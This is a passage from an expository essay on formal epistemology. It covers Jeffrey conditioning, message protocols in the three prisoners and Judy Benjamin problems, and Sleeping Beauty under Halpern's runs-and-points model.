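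Hartry Field proposed a different remedy in 1978. In his version of the rule, an experience supplies a multiplier for each alternative instead of a new credence, and multiplication gives the same result in any order. If the odds start even, a first look that raises the credence to 0.8 has a Bayes factor of 4. A second look that lowers the credence to 0.6 takes the odds from 4 to 1.5, so its Bayes factor is 0.375. If the second look came first, it would lower the credence to about 0.27, and the first look would then raise it to the same 0.6. This is why Wagner considers the worry about order unjustified.

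But multipliers do not solve the problem of the lamp. Across the two kinds of light, a red bean is on average about 3.5 times (0.9/0.26) as likely to look red as any other bean. The factor is 9 in light known to be normal and 1 in light known to be tinted. An observer who always uses 3.5 ends with a credence in red of 0.776, whether they learn that the light is tinted before or after the look. That is wrong in either order, because the correct credence is 0.5. An observer who chooses the factor to suit what is already known correctly stays at 0.5 if they learn about the tint first. If they learn about it second, after updating only their credence about the colour, they stay at 0.776. Here the order dependence is a fault, because the total evidence is the same.

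Weisberg presented this as a dilemma between commutativity, the requirement that the order of the evidence make no difference, and holism, the view that what an experience supports depends on one's background beliefs.

Konek recounts a related problem with fixed multipliers that Daniel Garber had already found. Someone glimpses a coin in poor light nine times and has exactly the same impression each time. The last eight glimpses add nothing to the first. But if every glimpse has a Bayes factor of 4 in favour of heads, the odds after nine are about 262,000 to 1. The right multiplier for a repeated glimpse is close to 1, and an observer can know that only by remembering the earlier glimpses.

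### A finer partition

The most conservative repair keeps Jeffrey's rule and changes the alternatives it is applied to. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies to Weisberg that rigidity clearly fails for the colours, so Jeffrey's rule never applied to them. The rule allows for later undermining if it is given a suitable partition, such as the four columns of the table. If the bean's look sets the credences in those columns to 0.621, 0.155, 0.069 and 0.155, learning of the tint lowers the credence in red to 0.5, as it should.

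This defends the rule successfully, but the user still has to supply the four numbers, which here came from conditioning on how the bean looked. The partition must also include every underminer that might come up later. Each further yes-or-no doubt, such as whether the observer is wearing coloured glasses, doubles the number of alternatives, so a partition for a bean that is either red or not, with ten such doubts, would need 2,048 alternatives.

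A strict Bayesian may see no problem here, since conditioning on how the bean looked handled the lamp correctly from the start. Weisberg extended the objection to two rivals of probability theory, ranking theory and Dempster–Shafer theory, but Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, denies that it is a problem for any of the three. Miller argues that conditioning is only part of the Bayesian account of perceptual learning, and that the other part can make two previously independent beliefs dependent.

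Gallow objects that conditioning on appearances doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the observer learns that someone has slipped them a drug that makes people misjudge how things look to them. That undermines "the bean looks red" as the lamp undermined "the bean is red", and a similar discovery could undermine "the bean seems to look red". A strict Bayesian can reply, much as Demski's commenter did, that there has to be a boundary somewhere. Gallow allows for that, and claims only that the standard rules are inconsistent with holism, not that holism is true.

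### Evidence that depends on a theory

Gallow's own rule builds the doubt into the evidence. In his example, Sabeen sees what looks like a red cube. Her credence that the lighting is normal is 0.9, her credence in trick lighting is 0.1, and she began evenly divided between red and green. Gallow represents her experience as a list: if the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red, and if it is a trick, she has no evidence about the colour. She updates separately under each theory and averages the results, using her old credences in the theories as weights:

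0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

If she then learns that the lighting is a trick, only the second part remains and her credence in red returns to 0.5.

Sabeen would be open to a sure loss if she simply conditioned on "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red" when the cube looked red, and on the matching statement about green when it looked green. The first statement rules out only a green cube in normal light, so conditioning on it would lower her credence in normal lighting from 9/10 to 9/11. A green-looking cube would lower it by the same amount. A bookmaker who knew this could charge her $99 for a bet that pays $110 if the lighting is normal, then buy it back for $90 whichever colour she saw. Gallow shows that the standard betting argument does not work against his own rule. That argument assumes that Sabeen might become certain that the lighting is normal and the cube is green, but no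 experience she could have would make her certain of that.

The simple form of the rule never changes the credences in the theories themselves, which leads to a mistake about the bean. If the red look is evidence under both theories of the lighting, the rule gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 instead of 0.776, because it doesn't account for a red look being more likely in tinted light. Gallow adds a correction that raises or lowers the credence in each theory according to how well it predicted the evidence the theories agree on. This raises the credence in a tint from 0.2 to 0.31 and restores the 0.776.

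The simple rule can also give different results when the order of two experiences changes. To prevent this, an agent has to keep its original credences and a record of all its evidence, and recalculate from the beginning each time. This is a burden, but the record also lets the agent trace where a belief came from. Gallow leaves open how to decide which list an experience supplies.

### Estimating the chance of an experience

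Konek's policy starts from a different problem. Suppose your left arm tingles on a train and your credence that you are about to have a heart attack jumps from 0.001 to 0.99. A stranger then points out that you have been leaning on your elbow for an hour. Before the tingling, you regarded leaning on your elbow as irrelevant to whether you would have a heart attack, so if you had updated by Jeffrey conditioning on "heart attack", the stranger's remark would leave your credence at 0.99.

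Konek recommends estimating the chance of having that very experience in each possible situation and then applying Bayes' theorem, rather than taking the 0.99 at face value. He puts that chance at 0.99 if you are having a heart attack, 0.1 if you are not but have been leaning on your elbow, and 0.01 if neither is true. With an even chance that you have been leaning, your credence in a heart attack should rise only to about 0.018. The stranger's remark then lowers it to about 0.01.

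This resembles the strict Bayesian approach, except that you make the estimates after the experience and need no earlier opinion about it. You do not have to make them consciously, as long as your credences change as if you had. Konek proves that the policy amounts to imitating a strict Bayesian who has a richer set of hypotheses and whose credences respect the objective chances. *Bayes rules all* (Gyenis 2014) similarly treats Jeffrey's rule as a special case of Bayesian conditioning on a richer set of propositions.

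Konek also gives two conditions for using Jeffrey's rule safely. The chance of the experience must be the same throughout each alternative, and the change in the odds between alternatives must match the ratio of those chances. The bean example doesn't meet the first condition, because the chance that a bean of another colour looks red varies from 0.1 to 0.9 with the light.

The argument for the policy is based on accuracy over an agent's whole life. Konek scores each sequence of credences by its total inaccuracy, counting each stage only in situations where the agent has the experiences that lead to it. For any sequence that violates the policy, some sequence that obeys the policy has lower expected inaccuracy under every possible assignment of objective chances. No other sequence has this advantage over one that obeys the policy. The reasoning is like that for choosing between two urns that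 held the same unknown mix of red and blue balls before someone added a red ball to the second. Anyone who wants to draw red should choose the second urn, whatever the mix.

This is a stronger result than the claim that an agent expects its own plan to do well, but it barely constrains the estimates, which need only be consistent with one another, with earlier updates and with the chances. Someone who put the chance of a tingling arm at 0.01 with or without the leaning could meet these requirements and still dismiss the stranger's remark. Konek accepts this, and regards making good estimates as a skill people learn in particular fields.

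### How a claim came to be true

In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) gives up rigidity for another reason. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and you have bet on three heads. You learn that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads. If all you get is a sign from behind a curtain that they did not both land tails, the probability that both landed heads is 1/3, and your bet has a 1/6 chance of winning. If instead you see one of the two coins land heads but cannot tell whose it is, the other coin still has an even chance of heads, so your bet has a 1/4 chance. Conditioning on "Al's coin or Betty's landed heads" gives 1/6 in both cases.

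Yablo's alternative, active conditioning, generalises Bayes' rule in the style of Jeffrey. It lets a learning event change both the probability of a claim and, given that the claim is true, the probability of each way it could be true. Gallow's troublesome conditional has the same form as the claim about the coins, because it is true if the lighting is a trick or the cube is red. If a red look raises the conditional's probability mainly by making it more probable that the cube is red, an agent need not become more suspicious of the lighting.

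An orthodox Bayesian would add the circumstances of learning to the evidence and condition on all of it. Yablo finds nothing definitely wrong with this but considers it poor guidance, for much the same reason as Demski, because one can nearly always find a description that fits afterwards. This complaint is fair when the description comes only after the answer, but with the coins, a short description is available at the time and the orthodox calculation is easy. Active conditioning has its own drawback, because two claims that are true in exactly the same situations can support different updates, so an agent has to store how it learned something as well as what it learned.

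### Forty uncertain looks

Jeffrey conditioning can lead away from the truth even when rigidity holds. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, describes a microbiologist, Freya, whose sample contains one of two strains of bacteria. A certain trait appears in 75% of the parts of strain A and in every part of strain B. Her sample contains strain B, but she starts with a credence of 0.5 in each strain. She inspects forty different parts, and each time her instrument leaves her 70% certain that the trait is present. The trait is always present, so she is right each time to think it more likely present than absent. Yet her credence in strain A rises to 0.6 after one inspection, 0.89 after ten and about 0.99 after forty.

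Before the first inspection, her credence that she would find the trait was 0.875. Entering 0.7 lowers it, which favours the strain in which the trait is less common. Since 0.7 is also below strain A's 75%, every later inspection pushes her the same way. Different starting credences don't prevent this. If she begins 99% confident of strain B, two inspections bring her down to 53%. The problem can also arise when the figure she enters varies. With five possible strains, in which the trait appears in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the parts, alternating between 0.9 and 0.6 eventually makes her almost certain of the 75% strain, although the trait is present every time.

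One may object that these observations are misleading after all, because a look that lowers Freya's credence in the trait from 0.875 to 0.7 has a Bayes factor of 1/3, which makes it evidence against the trait for her. Trpin replies that whether evidence is misleading should not depend on the observer's prior credences, and that the rule also performs badly when it moves someone towards the truth. Suppose an observer rolls a die with six blue faces, and the only alternative is that it has four blue faces and two red. If she starts with credence 0.01 in the all-blue die and is 70% sure after every roll that it landed blue, her credence in the all-blue die will rise but never exceed 0.1.

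The objection seems right about any single look, but the result is not harmless. If Freya knew that every inspection would leave her at 0.7, she could not coherently start at 0.875, because her present credence has to equal her expected future credence. A program that automatically sets its credence to its detector's 0.7 would make this mistake every time.

Trpin suggests that Freya might decline to update when she judges a look too insignificant to override what she already believes. Trpin acknowledges that someone almost certain of a falsehood could ignore all evidence that might correct it for the same reason.

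Entering the readings as virtual evidence works better here. If "70% certain" means that the reading is 7/3 times as likely with the trait as without it, each inspection favours strain B over strain A by 7 to 6. After forty inspections, the odds are about 476 to 1 in favour of strain B, the correct strain. This assumes that the instrument's errors are independent. If a single smear on the lens affected all forty readings, Freya should treat them as little more informative than one reading.

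## Three prisoners and a lost soldier: messages the receiver had not planned for

An instrument's reading depends on the instrument's state, but a message from a person also depends on what that person chose to report, and the receiver may not know how they chose. An old puzzle shows how much this matters. Two of three prisoners will die, and each has the same chance of surviving. One asks the jailer, who knows the outcome, to name one of the other two, B or C, who will die. He argues that this is harmless because at least one of them will die anyway, so the name can't reveal anything about his own chances. The jailer says "B". The prisoner now reasons that the survivor is either himself or C, so his chance has risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

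He would have reached 1/2 by the same reasoning if the jailer had said "C". So he could have predicted, before asking, that either answer would make him more hopeful. That violates the requirement that an agent's present credence equal its expected future credence.

### What else the jailer could have said

The asker left out how the jailer picks a name. If C is the survivor, the jailer has to say "B", because he will not name the asker and C will not die. If B is the survivor, he has to say "C". He has a choice only if the asker is the survivor. Let a be the probability that he says "B" in that case.

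| Survivor | Credence before asking | Probability that the jailer says "B" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The asker | 1/3 | a | a/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

After hearing "B", the asker's credence that he will survive should be

(a/3) / (a/3 + 1/3) = a/(1 + a).

If the jailer tosses a fair coin when he has a choice, *a* is 1/2 and the asker's chance of survival stays at 1/3. If the jailer says "B" whenever he can, *a* is 1 and the chance rises to 1/2. If he avoids saying "B" whenever he can, *a* is 0, and hearing "B" means C is the survivor and the asker will die. Conditioning only on the content of the message, that B will die, gives 1/2 in all three cases.

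The protocol is the rule that determines which message the agent receives in each possible state of the world. Once the asker takes it into account, his expectations are consistent again. If the jailer says "B" whenever he can, hearing "B" raises the asker's chance to 1/2, and hearing "C" lowers it to 0. The average, weighted by how often the jailer gives each answer, is still 1/3.

The Monty Hall puzzle has the same structure. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. If the host chooses at random when both of the other doors hide goats, the contestant's door still has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car and the remaining door has a 2/3 chance, so the contestant should switch.

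### When the content of a message is enough

In *Updating Probabilities*, Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern ask when an agent can safely ignore the protocol. They distinguish two sets of possibilities. The naive space contains only the states of the world that interest the agent, here the three possible survivors. The sophisticated space pairs each state with each message the agent could receive in it. In the prisoners' case, this space has four members, because the jailer has two possible answers if the asker survives and only one if either of the others does. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer if the agent knows the probabilities.

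The naive space is attractive because it is smaller. Grünwald and Halpern imagine a computer system that tracks which of 100 people have a disease. The system already has 2^100 states to consider, even without including the messages it might have received in each one.

Conditioning on content gives the right answer when the message is equally probable in every state in which it is true, which is also why rescaling worked with the log line. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. The jailer's answer "B" is true if either the asker or C survives. He gives it with probability a if the asker survives and 1 if C does, so the condition holds for "B" only if a is 1. But then he answers "C" with probability 0 if the asker survives and 1 if B does. So whatever the jailer's protocol, conditioning on content gives the wrong answer for at least one of his replies.

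The condition rarely holds for messages that can be true together. If an agent can receive one of two messages, each sent only when true, the condition holds for both only when the agent is already certain that both are true, or certain that they are not both true. With three messages, it can hold only in a few special patterns, such as when exactly two of them must be true. It holds under every protocol only when the messages all exclude one another, as the readings of a digital scale do.

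The condition also holds when the choice of question doesn't depend on the state of the world and the source answers truthfully. Suppose the prisoner had decided for himself to ask "Will B die?" and the jailer had said yes. The jailer would have been certain to say yes whether the survivor was the asker or C, so the asker's chance of surviving would really have risen to 1/2. He would have learned the same fact about B, but this time the jailer would have had no choice about what to reveal.

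Statisticians care about the condition because of missing data. In a drug trial, some patients drop out before the final measurement. If they were equally likely to drop out however the drug affected them, researchers can estimate its effect from those who stayed. *Updating Probabilities* mentions a real study in which physicians judged that the drug had affected the dropouts very differently from those who stayed. The observed data alone could not have shown this, because any pattern of observations from a finite set is compatible with coarsening at random. Likewise, a receiver who sees only the messages needs some other source of information about how the sender picks them.

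An agent reading a log has this problem if someone else selects the line. Suppose the log has two independent lines, each of which contains the word "production" with probability 0.9 on a live system and 0.3 in a test. A colleague checks both and shows the agent a line with the word if either has it. The agent will see the word with probability 0.99 if the system is live and 0.51 if it is a test. The Bayes factor is therefore about 1.9 instead of 3, and the agent's credence that the system is live should rise from 0.2 to 0.33, not 0.43. If the colleague had a hundred lines to choose from, seeing the word would provide almost no evidence.

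### The same condition for uncertain messages

Jeffrey conditioning needs a similar and stricter condition, which is the first of Konek's two: the experience must be equally probable throughout each alternative.

Suppose the jailer tosses a fair coin when he has a choice, but mumbles his answer. It sounds like "B", and the asker's credence that B will die rises from 2/3 to 0.9. Jeffrey conditioning splits the 0.9 evenly between the asker and C, as before, so the asker's chance of surviving becomes 0.45. This is too high, because the mumble is more probable if C survives, when the jailer must have said "B", than if the asker survives, when he might have said either name. Conditioning on the sound itself also gives B a 0.9 chance of dying, but it raises C's chance of surviving to 0.57 and leaves the asker's at 1/3.

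*Updating Probabilities* shows that under some protocols, Jeffrey conditioning is right for every possible report, as long as all the reports concern the same partition. There is no similar guarantee for the more general rule that philosophers have proposed for messages that Jeffrey conditioning cannot handle.

### A soldier who hears an "if"

Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, described such a message using Judy Benjamin, the heroine of the film *Private Benjamin*. She is a Blue Army soldier who gets lost during war games. The terrain has a Blue region and a Red region, each with a headquarters area and a second-company area, and she gives each of the four areas a credence of 1/4. She radios her own headquarters, where the duty officer doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory. Before the radio fails, the officer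 tells her that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red headquarters area.

Judy's list of places is complete, so she doesn't need new hypotheses, but she lacks a way to use the message. She can't condition on an area, because the message doesn't make any area certain. Jeffrey's rule would need new credences for a whole partition, and the message doesn't give them for Red and Blue or for the four areas. It gives only the ratio between her credences for the two Red areas, which is 3 to 1. It also directly changes her credence that she is in the headquarters area given that she is in Red, and Jeffrey's rule assumes that such conditional credences stay fixed.

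Judy might try to turn the message into a credence of 3/4 in the plain statement "I am not in Red, or I am in its headquarters area." But she already has that credence, so nothing would change. In *Learning From Conditionals*, Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) point out that the method also fails when the officer gives even odds. That message agrees with what Judy already believes, so it should leave her credences alone. But entering it as a credence of 1/2 in the same statement would lower her credence in Blue from 1/2 to 1/3.

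The best-known proposal is that Judy should accept the 3-to-1 ratio as a constraint on her new credences and otherwise change them as little as possible. Relative entropy measures the size of the change. It is the sum of Q × log(Q/P) over all the alternatives, where P is the old credence in an alternative and Q is the new one. Minimum relative entropy updating selects the credences that make this sum as small as the constraint allows. It gives the same results as Bayesian and Jeffrey conditioning wherever those apply.

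Let x be the new credence in Blue. The message requires credences of ¾(1 − x) in the Red headquarters area and ¼(1 − x) in the Red second-company area. The old credences were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the relative entropy is

x log(2x) + (1 − x)[log(1 − x) + ¾ log 3].

It is smallest where its slope is zero, which is where

2x/(1 − x) = 3^(3/4), or about 2.28.

This gives x = 0.533. Judy's credences in the Red headquarters and second-company areas become about 0.351 and 0.117.

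So her credence in Blue rises, although the officer seems to have told her nothing about whether she is in Blue. This happens because redistributing credence within Red adds more to the relative entropy when Red has more credence, so the total is slightly smaller if some credence moves from Red to Blue. With natural logarithms, the relative entropy is 0.0654 if Blue stays at 0.5 and 0.0633 if Blue rises to 0.533.

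Any uneven odds have this effect. A probability of 7/8 for the headquarters area raises Blue to about 0.58, and as that probability approaches 1, Blue approaches 2/3. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the second-company area also raise Blue to 0.533. Van Fraassen remarked that Judy seems to indulge in "wishful thinking", growing more confident that she is safe as the news about Red gets worse. Grove and Halpern (2013) report in *Probability Update* that van Fraassen's audiences overwhelmingly answered that Blue should stay at 1/2.

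The mathematician Peter Williams gave van Fraassen a reason to doubt the audiences' view that Judy's credence in Blue should stay at 1/2. If the officer's figure were exactly 1, Judy would learn that she is not in the Red second-company area. Conditioning on that fact would raise her credence in Blue to 2/3, because Blue held 1/2 of the remaining 3/4. If her credence should stay at 1/2 for every figure below 1, it has to jump to 2/3 when the figure reaches 1. Under the entropy rule, it rises continuously to 2/3 as the figure approaches 1.

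### What else the officer could have said

A protocol makes it possible to check these answers. Suppose the officer has a crude tracking device and always sends one of two messages: odds of 3 to 1 for the Red headquarters area, or 3 to 1 for the Red second-company area. If Judy is in the Red headquarters area, the officer sends the headquarters message with probability 3/4, and if she is in the Red second-company area, with probability 1/4. Given that she is in Red, the message is therefore accurate. If she is in Blue, the device still produces a reading, and the officer sends the headquarters message with probability t. On receiving it, Judy can condition in the usual way, and her credence in Blue becomes

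(t/2) / (t/2 + 1/4) = 2t/(1 + 2t).

The probability that she is in Blue after the same radio message depends on t. If t is 1/2, the probability stays at 1/2, as the audiences thought. If the device always favours headquarters when she is in Blue, t is 1 and the probability rises to 2/3. If it never does, t is 0 and the probability falls to 0.

The entropy rule's result of 0.533 is correct if t is 0.57. But the rule also gives 0.533 for the second-company message, which is correct only if the officer sends that message with probability 0.57 when Judy is in Blue. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the rule can't be correct for both messages. *Updating Probabilities* cites a stronger theorem by Teddy Seidenfeld, which shows that under very weak conditions, no protocol makes the entropy rule correct for reports of this form. Judy has the same problem as the asker, since she could foresee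 that every possible message would make her more confident that she is in Blue.

The entropy rule can give the right answer if the officer could also have sent a message that lowers Judy's credence in Blue. Suppose that whenever she is in Red, there is a 12% chance that the officer knows it and tells her. Otherwise the officer sends one of the two odds messages, choosing between them with equal probability if she is in Blue. Either odds message is then slight evidence for Blue, because Judy might have heard that she was in Red and didn't. Her credence in Blue should rise to about 0.53, which matches the entropy rule. If the officer knew more or less, the correct credence would be different.

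Anubav Vasudevan defends the rule in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020). According to McCutcheon's *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (2019), the defence has Judy charitably assume that the officer's report leaves out no relevant information. This assumption concerns how the officer chooses what to report, so it belongs in the protocol, where Judy can examine it.

Grove and Halpern defend the answer of 1/2 with a fuller protocol. They assume that the officer always reports headquarters' odds between the two Red areas and nothing else. Judy trusts headquarters but doesn't know its credences in the four areas, and she spreads her own credence evenly over every possible combination of them. The odds inside Red are then independent of headquarters' credence in Blue, so hearing them leaves Judy's credence in Blue at 1/2. This holds even if the reported figure is 1, which Grove and Halpern treat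 as a rounded number and not as news that an area has been ruled out.

They acknowledge that their assumptions matter a great deal. McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, calculates that an even spread makes headquarters' credence in Blue over 390 times as likely to lie between 0.267 and 0.268 as between 0 and 0.001. Yet headquarters could easily have strong evidence that a patrol is in Red. McCutcheon also notes that the officer in van Fraassen's version first admits being unsure whether Judy is in Red, which implies that headquarters has not ruled out Blue. If Judy thought there was a 10% chance that headquarters had ruled out Blue, and would have kept her credence in Blue at 1/2 without this admission, the admission should raise it to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

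McCutcheon simulated headquarters' evidence as a long poker game between four players, one for each area, who start with equal stacks. Each player's share of the chips represents headquarters' credence that Judy is in that area. The games stop at random points, and Judy's credence in Blue is the average share held by the two Blue players in games where the ratio of the two Red players' chips is about 3 to 1. This average was about 0.527 when games could last up to 75,000 hands, and about 0.492 when they could last up to 250,000, which represents a better-informed headquarters. Judy's credence in Blue therefore depends on how much she thinks headquarters knows, and can be above or below 1/2.

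How an ordinary conditional should change a listener's beliefs also depends on why the speaker says it. McCutcheon imagines hearing that if Romeo seduces Helena, they will marry. If the speaker means that Romeo is too honourable to seduce a woman he would not marry, a seduction becomes less likely. If the speaker means that Helena's father is waiting with a shotgun, the chance of a seduction may not change. A listener who doesn't know which is meant should choose a probability between those two results.

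### With no protocol to go on

Judy could not have prepared any of these protocols before she turned on the radio. *Updating Probabilities* observes that an agent may discover only after the message arrives that it needs a sophisticated space, and what that space should contain. Judy can still build one then, as Grove and Halpern recommend. They add that if careful thought about the source doesn't settle the answer, she may not understand the message well enough to update on it.

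Someone who already has an answer in mind can choose the probabilities to fit it, a danger Demski and Yablo saw in other cases. One safeguard is for Judy to work out what she would have concluded from the messages she didn't receive. If every message the officer could have sent would have raised her credence in Blue, she has made a mistake. This test can expose a bad protocol, but many protocols pass it, including those of all the officers with crude tracking devices. She needs facts about the officer to choose between them.

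Making the smallest change may not avoid that work, because "smallest" depends on how one measures change. Eva and colleagues compare several measures that all agree with Jeffrey conditioning where it applies but give different answers for Judy's message.

| Measure of change | New credence in Blue |
|---|---|
| Inverse relative entropy | 0.500 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.517 |
| Relative entropy | 0.533 |
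| Chi-squared divergence | 0.556 |

Inverse relative entropy swaps the roles of the old and new credences in the formula. It gives the popular answer, and Eva and colleagues prefer it because they argue that an agent who wants accurate credences should use it. But it also has the jump that Williams's argument exposed. The credence in Blue stays at 1/2 even if the odds are a million to one, but moves to 2/3 if the officer is certain.

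Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, also defend 1/2, using a rule that Richard Bradley proposed. McNamara (2024) gives its formula under the name Adams conditioning. The rule multiplies each credence inside Red by the new conditional credence divided by the old one, and leaves credences outside Red unchanged. The credence for the Red headquarters area rises from 1/4 to 1/4 × (3/4)/(1/2) = 3/8, the credence for the Red second-company area falls to 1/8, and Blue stays at 1/2. Douven and Romeijn show that this is a case of Jeffrey conditioning after all, with new weights of 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2. They get the 1/2 by assuming that the news is irrelevant to Blue, which is the point in dispute. The message itself does not give a weight for Blue.

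That assumption can lead to contradictions. Suppose the officer has ruled out the Red second-company area and nothing else. He could report this as "If you are in Red, you are certainly in its headquarters area." Someone who thinks this is irrelevant to whether Judy is in Blue will leave the probability of Blue at 1/2. He could also report it as "If you are not in the Red headquarters area, you are certainly in Blue." By the same reasoning, this is irrelevant to whether Judy is in the Red headquarters area, so the probability of that area stays at 1/4 and the probability of Blue rises to 3/4. McCutcheon points out that officers who reported in these two ways would send their messages in exactly the same circumstances, so Judy should respond to both in the same way.

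*The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) defends the entropy rule, arguing that its critics have misapplied assumptions of independence. But the three prisoners problem suggests a more basic flaw in all these measures. When the jailer says that B will die, every measure in the table reduces to conditioning on that fact and gives the asker a 1/2 chance of survival, even if he knows that the jailer tosses a fair coin and that the right answer is 1/3. A rule for finding the smallest change cannot make up for missing information about the sender, because it cannot use that information even when it is available.

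The remaining option is to admit that the evidence doesn't support a single number. An agent with imprecise credences has a set of credence functions instead of one. Huisman's *On Indeterminate Updating of Credences* (2022) argues that this is generally the rational response to messages like Judy's, and to any others people usually handle by minimising relative entropy. If the asker knows nothing about the jailer's habits, his credence in surviving after hearing "B" ranges from 0 to 1/2. If Judy knows only that the officer has a crude tracking device, her credence in Blue ranges from 0 to 2/3.

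These ranges reflect what the prisoner and the soldier know, but they have odd consequences. The asker began with a precise credence of 1/3. If the jailer had said "C", his credence would also have spread to the range from 0 to 1/2. He can therefore foresee that any answer will make his credence less precise, and he might reasonably prefer not to ask. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, discusses another known difficulty, that some imprecise credences fail to narrow as evidence comes in. If, for each possible value of a, the asker's set includes a credence function that gives that value a credence of 1, he could watch the jailer answer hundreds of other prisoners without learning anything about the jailer's habits, because conditioning never lowers a credence of 1.

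*Updating Probabilities* suggests that ignoring a message often works better than conditioning on its content. That is good advice for the prisoner who asks, whose credences will be exactly right if the jailer has no preference between naming B and naming C. Judy would lose information by ignoring the whole message, since she has no reason to doubt the officer's odds within Red. She could adopt those odds and leave her credence in Blue unchanged, which gives the same credences as Adams conditioning. This is easier to defend as a default than as a rule of rationality, because she can drop it as soon as she learns how the officer chooses what to report.

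How much precision she needs depends on what she has to decide. If she would walk in the open only with a credence above 0.9 that she was in Blue, she should stay hidden at every value in the range from 0 to 2/3. If 0.4 would be enough, the range includes values on both sides of her threshold, and she would do better to repair the radio and ask the officer what the other possible messages were.

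## Sleeping Beauty: an agent that has lost track of time or been restarted

An agent that has lost track of time may have started with no credence in what is now true, whereas Judy Benjamin gave every area on her map some credence before the radio message arrived. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. On Sunday, researchers tell Beauty that they will put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they will wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell one waking from another. The puzzle is what credence she should have, when she finds herself awake, that the coin landed heads.

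Some philosophers, called halfers, answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew all along that she would wake. Others, called thirders, answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of her wakings would follow heads.

Neither of the standard rules, Bayesian conditioning and Jeffrey conditioning, can derive Beauty's credences on waking from her credences on Sunday. On Sunday she gives credence 0 to both "today is Monday" and "today is Tuesday", so Bayesian conditioning on "today is Monday or Tuesday" would mean dividing by zero. Jeffrey conditioning lets her assign new credences to the two days, but it then has to average her old credences in heads given each day, which are also undefined. Beauty could leave the days out and update only her beliefs about the coin, which would keep her credence in heads at 1/2. But that assumes that losing track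 of the day shouldn't affect her credence in heads, which thirders deny.

### Runs and points

Computer programs often have no shared clock and discard data to save memory. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern, 2004) treats Beauty as a simple case of such a system. In its model, a run is one possible history of the system, and a point is a moment in a run. An information set contains all the points at which the agent has the same information, so the agent can't tell them apart.

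Beauty's experiment has two runs, heads and tails, each with probability 1/2. When she wakes, her information set contains three points: Monday in the heads run, and Monday and Tuesday in the tails run. Halpern compares two ways of deriving her probabilities for these points from the probabilities of the runs. The dividing method, which he and Mark Tuttle proposed in 1993, splits each run's probability among that run's points in the information set. The counting method, which he extracts from the philosopher Adam Elga's work, assigns every point the full probability of its run and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

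| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing method | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Counting method, before rescaling | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Counting method, after rescaling | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Beauty does not have to split the probability of tails evenly between the two tails days. Halpern and Tuttle gave the days no separate probabilities because nothing in the story determines them, and the dividing method gives 1/2 for heads however she splits the other 1/2.

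The two methods agree whenever every run the agent considers possible has the same number of points in the information set. They therefore always agree for an agent that always knows the time, because each run has only one such point. The gap between them grows as the number of points per run becomes more unequal. Halpern imagines a coin that lands heads with probability 0.99, with one waking on heads and 9,900 on tails. The counting method gives heads a weight of 0.99 and tails a weight of 0.01 × 9,900 = 99, so Beauty's credence in tails on waking is 99/99.99, or about 0.99. She goes to sleep on Sunday almost certain that the coin will land heads, yet knowing that she will wake almost certain that it landed tails.

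### Forgetting and not knowing the time

Halpern argues that the puzzle comes from asynchrony, meaning that the agent doesn't know what time it is, rather than from forgetting, which economists had blamed for similar puzzles. The same two runs also fit a case without forgetting, in which the agent can't feel time passing. She knows that someone has tossed a coin, and that an announcement will end the experiment after one round if it landed heads and after two if it landed tails. While she waits, she could be in the only round of the heads run or in either round of the tails run. *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (Titelbaum 2008) describes another version without memory loss, in which the researchers respond to tails by making a perfect copy of Beauty and waking both of them at once in identical rooms.

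Halpern proves that the dividing method still updates by conditioning for agents that forget nothing, whether or not they have a clock. The theorem covers claims about runs, such as how the coin landed. The agent's new credence in such a claim is its old credence given that the actual run is one it still considers possible. Waking rules out neither of Beauty's runs, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. The counting method lowers it to 1/3 even though she has ruled out neither run. It also violates the requirement that her present credence equal her expected future credence, because she knows on Sunday that her credence will drop.

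Halpern takes this to favour the dividing method. A thirder can answer that the theorem assumes what is in dispute. It takes into account only which runs the evidence rules out, while the thirder thinks that evidence about one's place in a run can also bear on which run it is. Halpern also acknowledges that whether Beauty forgets depends on the model. She counts as remembering everything if the model leaves out the time she spends asleep, but not if it includes that time, in which case the theorem no longer applies to her.

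### A prisoner with two clocks

Asynchrony causes trouble even where the two methods agree. In a puzzle that Frank Arntzenius credits to John Collins, a prisoner has two clocks that run perfectly, but clock A starts at 6 p.m. and clock B at 7 p.m. He knows that exactly one is right and gives each a credence of 1/2. He also knows that his light depends on a fair coin that has already been tossed. If the coin landed heads, the light will go out at midnight, and if it landed tails, the light will stay on. The two clocks and the coin give four possible runs, each with probability 1/4. Later he sees that clock A reads 11:30, clock B reads 12:30 and the light is on.

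| Accurate clock | Coin | True time | Light | Still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heads | 11:30 | On | Yes |
| A | Tails | 11:30 | On | Yes |
| B | Heads | 12:30 | Off | No |
| B | Tails | 12:30 | On | Yes |

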